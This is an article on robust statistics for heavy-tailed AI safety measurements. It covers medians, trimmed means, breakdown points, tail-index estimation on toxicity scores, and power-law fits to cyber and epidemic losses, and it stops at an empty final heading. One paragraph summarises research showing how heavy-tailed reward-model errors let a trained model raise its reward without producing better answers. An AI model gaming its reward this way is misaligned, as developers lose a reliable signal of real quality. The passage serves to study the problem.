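# Medians, quartiles and trimmed means for heavy-tailed AI safety measurements

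## What do means, medians, quartiles and trimmed means report?

Robust statistics is the study of summaries that change only slightly when a small share of the data changes, however extreme the new values are. The median, the quartiles and the trimmed mean are its simplest tools. Much of the subject goes back to the American statistician John Tukey (1915–2000), who also coined the term "exploratory data analysis" for examining data through simple summaries and plots before fitting a model.

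To measure the safety of an AI assistant, a developer or regulator collects conversations with it and scores each one for severity, with higher scores for worse outputs or incidents. Often nearly every conversation scores zero, and the few that score very high make up most of the harm. The mean and standard deviation depend heavily on these rare high scores, while the median and other robust summaries hardly depend on them. Statisticians developed robust summaries largely for data whose extreme values were likely to be mistakes, but a severe safety incident may be the most important fact in the record.

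### The summaries and their formulas

The definitions are easy to check by hand on a small data set. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reworked ten numbers that textbooks had long printed as an example of normally distributed data. Each number is the difference between two sleeping drugs, in hours of extra sleep, for one patient. Two patients had a difference of 1.3 hours, four had less (0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) and four had more (1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6). In the formulas, n is the number of values, x(1) is the smallest and x(n) is the largest.

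| Summary | Definition | Formula | Sleep data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the values divided by their number | x̄ = (x(1) + … + x(n)) / n | 1.58 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | s = √[((x(1) − x̄)² + … + (x(n) − x̄)²) / n] | 1.17 |
| Quantile at level q | Value that a share q of the data does not exceed | Q(q) = smallest x with (number of values ≤ x) / n ≥ q | Q(0.9) = 2.4 |
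| Median | Middle value | x((n+1)/2) for odd n; average of x(n/2) and x(n/2 + 1) for even n | 1.3 |
| Lower and upper quartile | Quantiles at levels 1/4 and 3/4 | Q(1/4), Q(3/4) | 1.0 and 1.8 |
| Interquartile range | Distance between the quartiles | Q(3/4) − Q(1/4) | 0.8 |
| Five-number summary | Minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile, maximum | x(1), Q(1/4), median, Q(3/4), x(n) | 0, 1.0, 1.3, 1.8, 4.6 |
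| Trimmed mean | Average after removal of the g lowest and g highest values | (x(g+1) + … + x(n−g)) / (n − 2g) | 1.40 with g = 1 |
| Winsorized mean | Average after the g lowest and g highest values move to the nearest remaining value | (g·x(g+1) + x(g+1) + … + x(n−g) + g·x(n−g)) / n | 1.44 with g = 1 |

The patient with 4.6 hours accounts for most of the disagreement in the last column. Hampel computed eleven estimates of the typical difference. The mean was 1.58, and the other ten all fell between 1.24 and 1.40.

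Standard deviations and quartiles depend on the convention used to calculate them. Many programs divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation, which matters for ten values but hardly at all for a thousand. Quartiles have several rules. *Letter-value plots* (Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham, 2011) gives Tukey's, which puts the quartiles at position (m + 1)/2 from each end, where m is n/2 rounded up to a whole number. For ten values, that is the third value from each end. For a thousand, it is position 250.5, halfway between the 250th and 251st values.

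A 5% trimmed mean normally leaves out 5% of the values at each end, or 10% in total, but some spreadsheet programs remove only 5% in total, according to *Alpha-Trimmed Mean*, a help page for the statistical software JMP. Every trimming percentage below is the share removed from each end.

In finance, value-at-risk is a high quantile of losses, and expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond it.

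### Breakdown point and influence

If a clerk copies the 4.6 as 46, the mean rises from 1.58 to 5.72 and the standard deviation from 1.17 to 13.4. The median, both quartiles, the trimmed mean and the Winsorized mean do not change.

The breakdown point measures this difference as the smallest share of the data that, if altered, can move a summary without limit. Altering one value can move the mean by any amount, and one value is a negligible share of a large sample, so the mean has a breakdown point of 0. The standard deviation, minimum and maximum also have a breakdown point of 0. A trimmed mean's breakdown point is the share trimmed from each end. With 1,000 values and 5% trimmed from each end, trimming removes up to 50 extreme values on one side, but not a 51st. A quartile has a breakdown point of 25%, and the median has one of 50%.

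A summary's breakdown point is the share of values that must be corrupted before the summary can be moved arbitrarily far. *M-estimates and robust location estimates (2003)*, a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that this share cannot exceed 50% for summaries that shift along with the data. Once half of the values come from somewhere else, nothing in the sample shows which half is genuine.

A high breakdown point is not a goal in itself. Peter Huber, one of the founders of the field, wrote in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%. The measure also assumes that the scale has no upper limit. If graders score severity from 0 to 10, altering one conversation in a thousand moves the mean by at most 0.01.

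Influence is the finer measure: how far does one added value move a summary, depending on where it lands? Tukey's version, the sensitivity curve, compares a summary T before and after the addition of a value x:

SC(x) = n · [T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The factor n makes samples of different sizes comparable. For the mean, the expression reduces to x minus the mean of the existing values, which increases linearly with x and has no upper limit. An eleventh patient with 46 hours would raise the mean of the sleep data from 1.58 to 5.62, and one with 460 hours would raise it to 43.3.

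The median of these data would stay at 1.3 wherever the eleventh value fell, because two patients in the middle share that value. In general, a single value can move the median at most to a neighbouring value.

A trimmed value still affects the trimmed mean through its rank, but not through its size. Suppose an eleventh patient is added and one value is removed at each end. A new value of 2.0 raises the 10% trimmed mean from 1.40 to 1.47, and a new value of 4.6 raises it to 1.76. Any larger value, whether 46 or 46,000, also gives 1.76, because it is trimmed in place of the old 4.6, which is then included in the average. Tukey had wanted this effect from Winsorizing, and Huber recounts that trimming turned out a few years later to produce it.

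Hampel's influence curve is the same idea for a whole population F in place of a sample. It mixes in a tiny share ε of data at the single point x (written δₓ) and measures the change in T per unit of admixture:

IC(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

A summary with a bounded influence curve is robust to small amounts of bad data, and its breakdown point is the amount of bad data needed to make it fail completely.

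### Where the ideas come from

Tukey learned to distrust extreme values from Charles Winsor, the biometrician after whom he named Winsorizing. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) reprints a passage in which Tukey states Winsor's principle that one should note whether a wild observation is high or low but not trust its size.

In a 1960 paper, Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the average absolute distance from the mean. For purely normal data, the standard deviation is the best measure. The average absolute distance is only 88% as efficient, so an analyst using it needs 100 observations to match what the standard deviation achieves with 88. Tukey then mixed in a small share ε of a second normal population with the same mean and three times the standard deviation, and asked how large ε must be for the average absolute distance to become the more efficient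 measure. His answer was 1.8%. Huber later corrected it to 0.18%, which, as Kafadar notes, is about two observations in a thousand. Contamination on that scale is almost impossible to see in the data.

Contamination reduces the mean's efficiency less than the standard deviation's, but the loss is still substantial. At 10% contamination the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, according to Hampel, and the median becomes more efficient, while a 6% trimmed mean keeps more than about 95% over the whole range from 0 to 10%. When the data are normal, the standard error of the median is about 25% larger than that of the mean, according to the statistics writer John D. Cook. He also shows that with 1% contamination, the median becomes more accurate than the mean once the contaminating values spread more than about eight times as widely as the rest.

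Huber published the first general theory of robust estimation in 1964. Hampel introduced the influence curve and the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls that he wanted a simple indication of how far one could trust calculations based on tiny changes. He was inspired by J. L. Hodges's work on the tolerance of extreme values. His rule of thumb is that the influence curve predicts very accurately up to about a quarter of the breakdown point.

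In 1970–71, Tukey, Huber, Hampel and colleagues at Princeton ran a large simulation that tested some 68 estimators of a central value under about 40 combinations of sample size and error distribution. All the distributions were symmetric, which limits what we can learn from the study about severities, because severities cluster at zero and have a long tail in only one direction.

Tukey's *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977, preliminary edition 1970–71) brought the median, the quartiles and their associated plots into everyday use. Hoaglin (2003), in *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*, lists resistance as one of the four main themes of *Exploratory Data Analysis* and defines it as "insensitivity to localized misbehavior in data". Tukey called a summary resistant if it changes little when a few values in the sample change, and robust if it is stable under small changes in the underlying population.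 The two properties are equivalent for most practical purposes, by a theorem of Hampel's.

The "misbehavior" that the founders of robust statistics had in mind was blunders, such as misplaced decimal points, copying errors and readings from the wrong subject. Hampel collected reports from industry, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5–10% of the values in a data set are typically wrong. He also said that robust methods do not fit when the members of a population truly differ a great deal, as incomes do, and the analyst wants their expected value. The analyst must then take great care over the tail and otherwise "hope and pray".

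Extreme values in safety records can be errors or accurate measurements. For example, an automated grader may give the top severity score to a harmless joke or to a real conversation that deserves it.

Hampel's exception depends on the idea of a target quantity, the feature of the whole population that an analyst wants to estimate from a sample. In a symmetric population the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are equal, so the analyst only has to decide which sample figure comes closest to that shared value. In a lopsided population they differ, and a precise estimate of the median is not an estimate of the mean. Tukey recognized this in 1962. In a passage that Hoaglin quotes, he urged statisticians to start with an estimator and find out what it can reasonably be said to estimate.

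### Heavy tails, skewness and zeros

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls off so slowly, like a power law, that single extreme values can dominate the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x of at least 1

A smaller Pareto exponent a means a heavier tail. Extreme value theory uses the tail index ξ, which equals 1/a for this distribution. With a = 1, one value in 10 exceeds 10, one in 100 exceeds 100 and one in 1,000 exceeds 1,000. Under an exponential distribution with P(X > x) = e^(−x), about one value in 22,000 exceeds 10, and one in roughly 3 × 10^43 exceeds 100. Under a power law, multiplying a severity threshold by 10 always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor.

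The median of a Pareto population is 2^(1/a). Its mean is the area under the curve P(X > x), which is 1 + 1/(a − 1) = a/(a − 1) when a exceeds 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is finite only when a exceeds 2. For a = 1.5, the median is 1.59 and the mean is 3. The worst fraction p of the values makes up a fraction p^(1 − 1/a) of the total, so the worst 1% accounts for 10% of all harm at a = 2, 22% at a = 1.5 and 66% at a = 1.1.

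Skewness, or lopsidedness, is a different property from having heavy tails. NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates this in its statistics handbook with samples of 10,000 random numbers from several distributions. The exponential sample is skewed, with a mean of 1.001 and a median of 0.684, yet its tail is light. The sample from the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell with power-law tails on both sides, has a median of −0.016 and a mean of 3.70. Its values range from about −29,000 to 89,000, and the largest alone adds 8.9 to the mean.

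Data that consist mostly of zeros are different again. Suppose a test gives each of 1,000 conversations a 0 for a pass and a 1 for a failure, and 20 fail. The median is 0, both quartiles are 0, and the 5% trimmed mean is 0, but the tail is not heavy, since no score can exceed 1. It helps to split such data into two parts, the share p of conversations with any harm at all and the distribution of severity among those:

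P(X > x) = p · P(X > x, given some harm), for x of at least 0

When many conversations score zero, p, the share that are harmful, is small. Whether the tail is heavy depends entirely on how severity is distributed among the harmful conversations, and there may be very few of those to study.

### Two invented assistants

Two imaginary AI assistants show how far the summaries can part company. Evaluators have scored 1,000 conversations with each.

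| Severity | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 400 |
| 1 | 16 | 600 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Assistant A is harmless in 98% of conversations and catastrophic in one. Assistant B does minor harm in most conversations and never anything worse.

| Summary | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Total severity | 1,046 | 600 |
| Mean | 1.046 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 31.6 | 0.49 |
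| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Lower quartile | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Upper quartile | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 1 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 1 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 0 | 0.61 |
| 5% Winsorized mean | 0 | 0.6 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the 50 lowest-scoring and 50 highest-scoring conversations. For A, the top 50 include all 20 harmful conversations, so only zeros remain and the trimmed mean is 0. For B, trimming removes 50 zeros and 50 ones, which leaves 550 ones among 900 conversations and a trimmed mean of 0.61.

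A single conversation accounts for 96% of A's total and 99.9% of the sum of squares used to compute its standard deviation. Without it, A's mean would be 0.046, about a thirteenth of B's. With it, A has a higher mean, standard deviation and maximum than B, but a lower median, upper quartile and trimmed mean.

Twenty harmful conversations, sixteen of them with the same score, are far too few to fit a Pareto exponent with any confidence, so these figures also do not establish that A's severities follow a power law.

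The mean also assumes that one conversation of severity 1,000 is exactly as bad as a thousand conversations of severity 1. Medians and quartiles require only that the evaluators rank the conversations correctly. If the evaluators had scored A's worst conversation at 100, A's mean would be 0.146, well below B's. A's mean is higher than B's only if that conversation scores above 554.

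## Are AI safety measurements really heavy-tailed?

Most scales in AI safety testing do not go high enough for an evaluator to give a conversation a severity of 1,000. Safety data come in four kinds, and the word "tail" means something different for each.

### Four kinds of safety data

Many tests record only whether an output passed or failed, and such data have no heavy tail. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and a share p of outputs fail, the mean is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the median is 0 whenever p is below one half. The mean and the number of outputs determine the whole data set, apart from its order.

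Other tests use scores with a ceiling, such as a judge model's rating from 1 to 10 or a toxicity classifier's output between 0 and 1. These scores cannot strictly follow a power law, because the probability of exceeding the ceiling is zero, but they can still be very lopsided below it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a bounded distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

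Query-level risk is the probability that a model answers a given query harmfully, so it also cannot exceed 1. But it may be one in ten for one query and one in a billion for another, so its logarithm is easier to study. In this literature, "tail risk" usually refers to how rarely a model misbehaves, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), not to how much harm follows.

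The remaining kind is a loss with no practical ceiling, such as money, deaths or stolen records. A power law can hold over many orders of magnitude only for this kind, and even then the world's wealth or population eventually sets a limit. Assistant A's severities resemble this kind, while assistant B's are pass/fail data.

### How to test a tail

The bulk of a data set contains little information about its extremes. Analysts therefore choose a high threshold u, keep only the values above it, and study the exceedances, which are the distances y = x − u by which those values pass the threshold. Under broad conditions, the exceedances over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

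P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the exceedances and the tail index ξ sets the shape of the tail. The tail is heavy if ξ is above zero. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is below zero, the distribution ends at u − σ/ξ. For a Pareto population with exponent a, the probability on the left is exactly (1 + y/u)^(−a), so ξ = 1/a, as before, and σ = u/a. The mean is therefore infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

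The usual estimation method, maximum likelihood, picks the ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable. For large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. A thousand conversations with a threshold at the 95th percentile give 50 exceedances, so the standard error is at least 0.14 for any heavy tail.

The Hill estimator is simpler and works only for heavy tails. It averages log(x/u) over all values x above the threshold u, because in a Pareto population these logarithms average 1/a. Suppose the threshold is 10 and four conversations exceed it, with severities of 20, 50, 200 and 1,000. Dividing by 10 gives 2, 5, 20 and 100, whose natural logarithms average 2.48, so ξ is about 2.5 and a is about 0.4. With four values, the standard error is half the estimate.

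Analysts also plot the average excess over a threshold u against u. This average stays level for an exponential tail and rises in a straight line for a Pareto tail, where it equals u/(a − 1) if a is above 1. All of these methods depend on the choice of u. If u is too low, ordinary values distort the fit, and if it is too high, few values remain.

### Tests on reward models and toxicity scores

Interest in the tail index of language-model scores grew out of a problem in training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model makes errors, so developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, because extreme rewards are then not very rare. A model can give a probability of about c/t to rewards above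 t, which raises its average reward by about c. The penalty for doing so shrinks to zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore increase without limit while the answers get no better. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true quality of the answers, the penalty works.

To find out which case applied, they scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two small reward models, and another 16,000 strings written by the language model Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal. The exception was the larger model's scores for random strings, where the Hill estimate of about 0.20 would correspond to a = 5, with a finite mean and variance. They concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails. This is indirect evidence about the errors, which nobody can observe separately from the rewards, and it is not evidence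 about how much harm an answer does.

A stricter test came two years later. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ can distinguish language models that are alike in their mean and in their expected shortfall, here the average of the worst tenth of scores. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each continued 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for toxicity testing. The classifier Detoxify then gave every continuation a toxicity probability. Zhou had preregistered five checks that a pair of models must pass before a difference in ξ could count:

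1. The means are equivalent: the 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within ±0.10.
2. The expected shortfalls are equivalent, with a tolerance of ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

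A pair that passed all five also needed confidence intervals for ξ that did not overlap, and estimates more than 0.10 apart.

| Model | ξ of toxicity probability (95th percentile) | Fit test, p | ξ after logit transform (99th percentile) | Fit test, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
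| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The toxicity probabilities appeared to have extremely heavy tails. Mistral-Nemo's ξ of 1.21 would imply an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. The fit test also rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for three of the four models (p < 0.05).

Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Scores of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999 become 0, 4.6 and 6.9, respectively. On this scale the fit test passed for every model, and ξ was near zero or slightly below it.

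Small samples produced another misleading result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added noise to the internal representation of Qwen's input, and ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The fit test passed in both conditions, but each estimate rested on only 100 exceedances. The standard error formula gives about 0.26 for their difference, so the increase of 0.28 was barely more than one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

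The same standard error shows how many exceedances each model needs for a comparison of two tail indices:

n ≥ 2 · (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

Δξ is the true difference to be detected. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With ξ near 0 and Δξ = 0.10, the formula gives about 1,570 exceedances per model. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, that takes 31,400 prompts, slightly more than Zhou used. Halving Δξ quadruples the requirement. Raising the true ξ from 0 to 1 also quadruples it, because of the factor (1 + ξ)². Zhou found ξ values near 0.9 on the probability scale, which would require roughly 5,700 exceedances, far more than even the full run provided.

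These figures are minimums because Zhou's rule can miss real differences. In simulations with a true difference of exactly 0.10, the rule detected one only about 46% of the time, because half of the estimates fell below the 0.10 cutoff.

A third false positive came from the choice of threshold. At the 97th percentile of the logit scores, the estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. The difference disappeared at neighbouring thresholds. Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.17 across thresholds, so an analyst who reported only the 97th percentile would have mistaken noise for a real difference between the models.

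None of the six possible pairs met all the conditions. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in mean and expected shortfall to test the hypothesis. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou acknowledges that one pair just under the cutoff is weak evidence that no difference exists.

The logit results also rest on only about 300 exceedances, the scores above the 99th percentile of 30,000, while the third check requires 500. Zhou chose the 99th percentile as the threshold after seeing the data, although no pair passed at any of the other four thresholds either.

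Zhou repeated the analysis with a score that has no upper limit, the average improbability of each continuation under another language model. The generalized Pareto distribution failed the fit test for every model. The highest-scoring continuations were a mixture of code fragments, boilerplate and stray formatting, and no single tail formula fitted this mixture.

### How a change of scale makes a tail lighter

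Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed readings to the ceiling at 1, but the accompanying proof shows that many scores just under a ceiling push the estimate of ξ towards −1, the opposite of a heavy-tailed reading. This happened with Mistral-Nemo's toxicity probabilities at the 99th percentile, where ξ was −1.01. The proof does not explain estimates of +0.9 to +1.2.

A more likely explanation is that the toxicity scores do resemble a power law over most of their range. In the pilot, the worst tenth of Qwen's scores averaged about 0.02, so the 95th percentile cannot have been above about 0.04. The scores above that percentile could therefore spread over a factor of at least 24 before reaching the ceiling. For small scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and an exponential tail in the logarithm is a power law in the score. If so, the scores are "effectively heavy-tailed" in Kwa and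 colleagues' sense, up to the ceiling.

The same arithmetic limits what the logit result can show. If X follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, then

P(log X > t) = P(X > e^t) = e^(−at)

This is an exponential tail, with ξ = 0, for any a. A logarithm turns even a power law with an infinite mean into a light tail. The logit does something similar near the ceiling, where it is close to −log(1 − s). For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their logits have an exponential tail. Most smoothly distributed scores would therefore give a ξ near zero after a logit transform. That may also be part of why ξ did not separate the four models.

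The choice of scale can change whether a measurement appears to have an upper limit. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) analysed wave heights in the North Sea. For the heights, ξ was −0.12, which implies a highest possible wave. For the squared heights, which are proportional to the drag force on an offshore platform, ξ was 0.11, which implies no upper limit. The estimated height of the once-in-a-century wave was 14.7 metres using heights and 16.3 metres using squared heights from the same storms. For power-law data, raising every value to the power λ multiplies ξ by λ, and the logarithm corresponds to λ = 0. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives a similar example from epidemics, where the number of deaths follows a power law but the exponential growth rate that produces them has a thin tail.

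Deaths and dollars are fairly clear scales for harm, but a toxicity probability measures how confident a classifier is that a text is toxic. Zhou prints three continuations by Mistral-Nemo that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998. One is a fictional murderer's threat, one is a football fan's rant about a losing season, and one reports an argument between passengers. Few people would call them equally harmful. Neither the probability nor its logit is calibrated to harm, so even if the logit has a light tail, the harm itself could have a heavy tail, a light tail or a ceiling.

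The choice of scale can reverse a safety ranking. Of the two invented assistants, assistant A is worse on average on the original severity scale. If the evaluators recorded log₁₀(1 + severity) instead, assistant A's mean would be 0.011 and assistant B's 0.18, making B worse by a factor of about 16.

### What incident and disaster records show

Incident records measure harm more directly than classifier scores do, but there seems to be no published estimate of a tail index for the severity of AI incidents. The available ratings are too coarse to estimate one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), so all losses bad enough for a 5 get the same number. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker and used only the order of the ratings, because the step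 from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5, so the median and both quartiles are 1. Whether those ten incidents caused most of the money lost cannot be determined from the ratings.

The number of news reports about an AI incident measures attention, so it can't substitute for a measure of severity. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped news reports by the AI incident they describe. The counts were lopsided in the data they used to train their grouping method. Most incidents had only a few reports, and even large ones rarely had more than 40 to 50.

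Data breaches, cyberattacks and epidemics have better records. Several groups have fitted power laws to them:

- Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each data breach.
- Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, did the same for later breaches in the United States and separated out those caused by hackers.
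- *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) covers monetary losses from cyber events.
- Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims to count the victims of more than 150 cyber events that each hit at least two organizations.
- Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC.

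| Quantity | Study | Pareto exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Identities lost per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Records per hacking breach, US, since 2014 | Wheatley and colleagues | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Monetary loss per cyber event, 2008–2020 | *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* | below 1 |
| Victims per multi-victim cyber event, 2020–2024 | Henderson and colleagues | 0.74 |
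| Deaths per epidemic | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 |

These exponents are very low. Insurers usually assume a value between 1 and 2 for major damage claims, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024). If the exponent is below 1 and the power law continues forever, the mean is infinite. Comparing exponents across papers requires checking the definition, because some papers give the exponent of the density, which is larger by 1. Henderson and colleagues, for instance, report 1.74, which corresponds to a = 0.74. With that value, events ten times as large are 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times as rare.

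Real losses have an upper limit. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and Wheatley and colleagues put the largest possible data breach at tens of billions of records. A limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the limit's value. With a = 0.35, a limit ten times as high makes the mean about 4.5 times as large. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as the limit in their model of epidemic deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 victims, they estimated a mean death toll of 20.1 million, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million for the recorded ones.

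A more serious objection is that other distributions fit just as well. The main rival is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. It can be extremely lopsided, but its mean and variance are always finite, and far enough out its tail falls faster than any power law. For US hacking breaches, the lognormal and a Pareto distribution with a ceiling were statistically indistinguishable. Henderson and colleagues also found that the lognormal fit their cyber events no worse than the power law, but kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the epidemic data and found a power law possible but not established. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows why the usual plots can mislead. Simulated lognormal data with a finite mean produce similar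 plots, because the convergence that would reveal the finite mean is very slow.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The epidemic estimate, ξ = 1.62, comes from only about 25 epidemics above the threshold and has a standard error of 0.52. The 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, so the mean could be finite, as it is when ξ is below 1.

Published summaries of cyber losses allow a rough check. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. Under a single power law, the share would fall by the same factor at each step. Instead it falls by a factor of 3.6 and then 8.2, so the tail becomes steeper, as it would with a lognormal distribution or an upper limit on losses. The mean loss is about 160 times the median and lies above the 90% quantile. A lognormal distribution with the same ratio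 would put the mean at the 94% quantile, so a power law is not needed to explain where the mean lies.

Some power-law fits deserve less confidence than they are given. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.33 for losses from cryptocurrency exploits and cites a goodness-of-fit test with p below 0.001 as confirmation. In the standard version of this test, p is the share of simulated power-law samples that fit worse than the real data, so a value this small is evidence against the power law. Henderson and colleagues, who treat values above 0.1 as support, obtained 0.52.

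Counts of records or victims also differ from the damage done. Wheatley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the cost of moderate-sized breaches grows as the 0.76th power of the number of records. If that held for the largest breaches too, a tail exponent of 0.35 for records would become 0.46 for costs, which is a somewhat lighter tail, but the mean would still be infinite without an upper limit on costs.

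The recorded losses remain concentrated despite these objections. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the average epidemic killed 4.9 million people and the median one killed 76,000. The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters mainly for forecasts of events larger than any on record. Henderson and colleagues extrapolated their power law to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data. They expect one such event every 206 years on average, but that estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years across their resampled data sets.

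AI incidents could follow the same pattern, especially if many organizations depend on the same model, as they already do on the same software. The evidence so far is only suggestive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident seem to be rising, and warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses a large public database of cyber incidents to classify the ways an AI agent can cause losses, but not to estimate how often such losses happen.

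Risk models for AI therefore have to assume the shape of the tail. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the loss distribution of a comparable system without AI and adds a small probability ε of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts can set both ε and the tail parameter ξ by judgement until real data are available. Any expected shortfall calculated this way depends on the assumed tail. Under the stricter rule in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, analysts should report value-at-risk or expected shortfall only when they have a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise, they should describe stress scenarios and give bounds on the loss.

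## Why do the mean and standard deviation fail under heavy tails, and what do robust estimators repair?

If an assistant's severities follow the Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, their mean is 3, their median is 1.59 and their variance is infinite. The average severity over enough conversations will still be close to 3, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean. But the law does not specify how many conversations are enough, and the number can be very large.

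### How slowly the mean converges

When the variance is finite, the error of the sample mean shrinks like 1/√n, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes 100 times the data. When a lies between 1 and 2, the largest values determine the error. The largest of n Pareto values is typically about n^(1/a), the level that one value in n exceeds. Its contribution to the mean is therefore about

n^(1/a) / n = n^(1/a − 1)

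For a = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3). The largest of 1,000 values is around 100 and adds 0.1 to the mean, while the largest of a million is around 10,000 and adds 0.01. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes 1,000 times as much data.

| Pareto exponent a | Error of the mean shrinks like | Data needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 1 million times |
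| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 100 billion (10^11) times |
| 1 or below | no convergence | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the sample mean keeps growing as the record gets longer. Henderson and colleagues found an exponent of 0.74 for victims of cyber events. At that exponent, a record ten times as long typically has an average 2.2 times as high, until the values reach some physical limit.

These rates hold for very large samples, and at ordinary sizes the mean of such data converges even more slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) compares distributions by a number κ, defined so that the expected absolute error of a sum of n values grows like n^(1/(2 − κ)). κ is 0 for normal data. For a Pareto population with a = 1.5, κ is 0.63 over the first 100 values, so averaging 100 conversations reduces the expected error by a factor of only 3.5, compared with 10 for normal data.

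A finite variance helps a great deal, but the mean of heavy-tailed data still needs a larger sample than the mean of normal data to be equally accurate. By the κ values in Taleb's paper, it takes about 60 Pareto values with a = 3 to match the accuracy of 30 normal values with the same average deviation. Taleb gives a much higher figure, 543, but his conversion formula does not follow from the definition of κ. The formula uses an exponent of 1/(1 − κ), whereas setting the two expected errors equal gives (2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ).

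### Why a typical sample looks too safe

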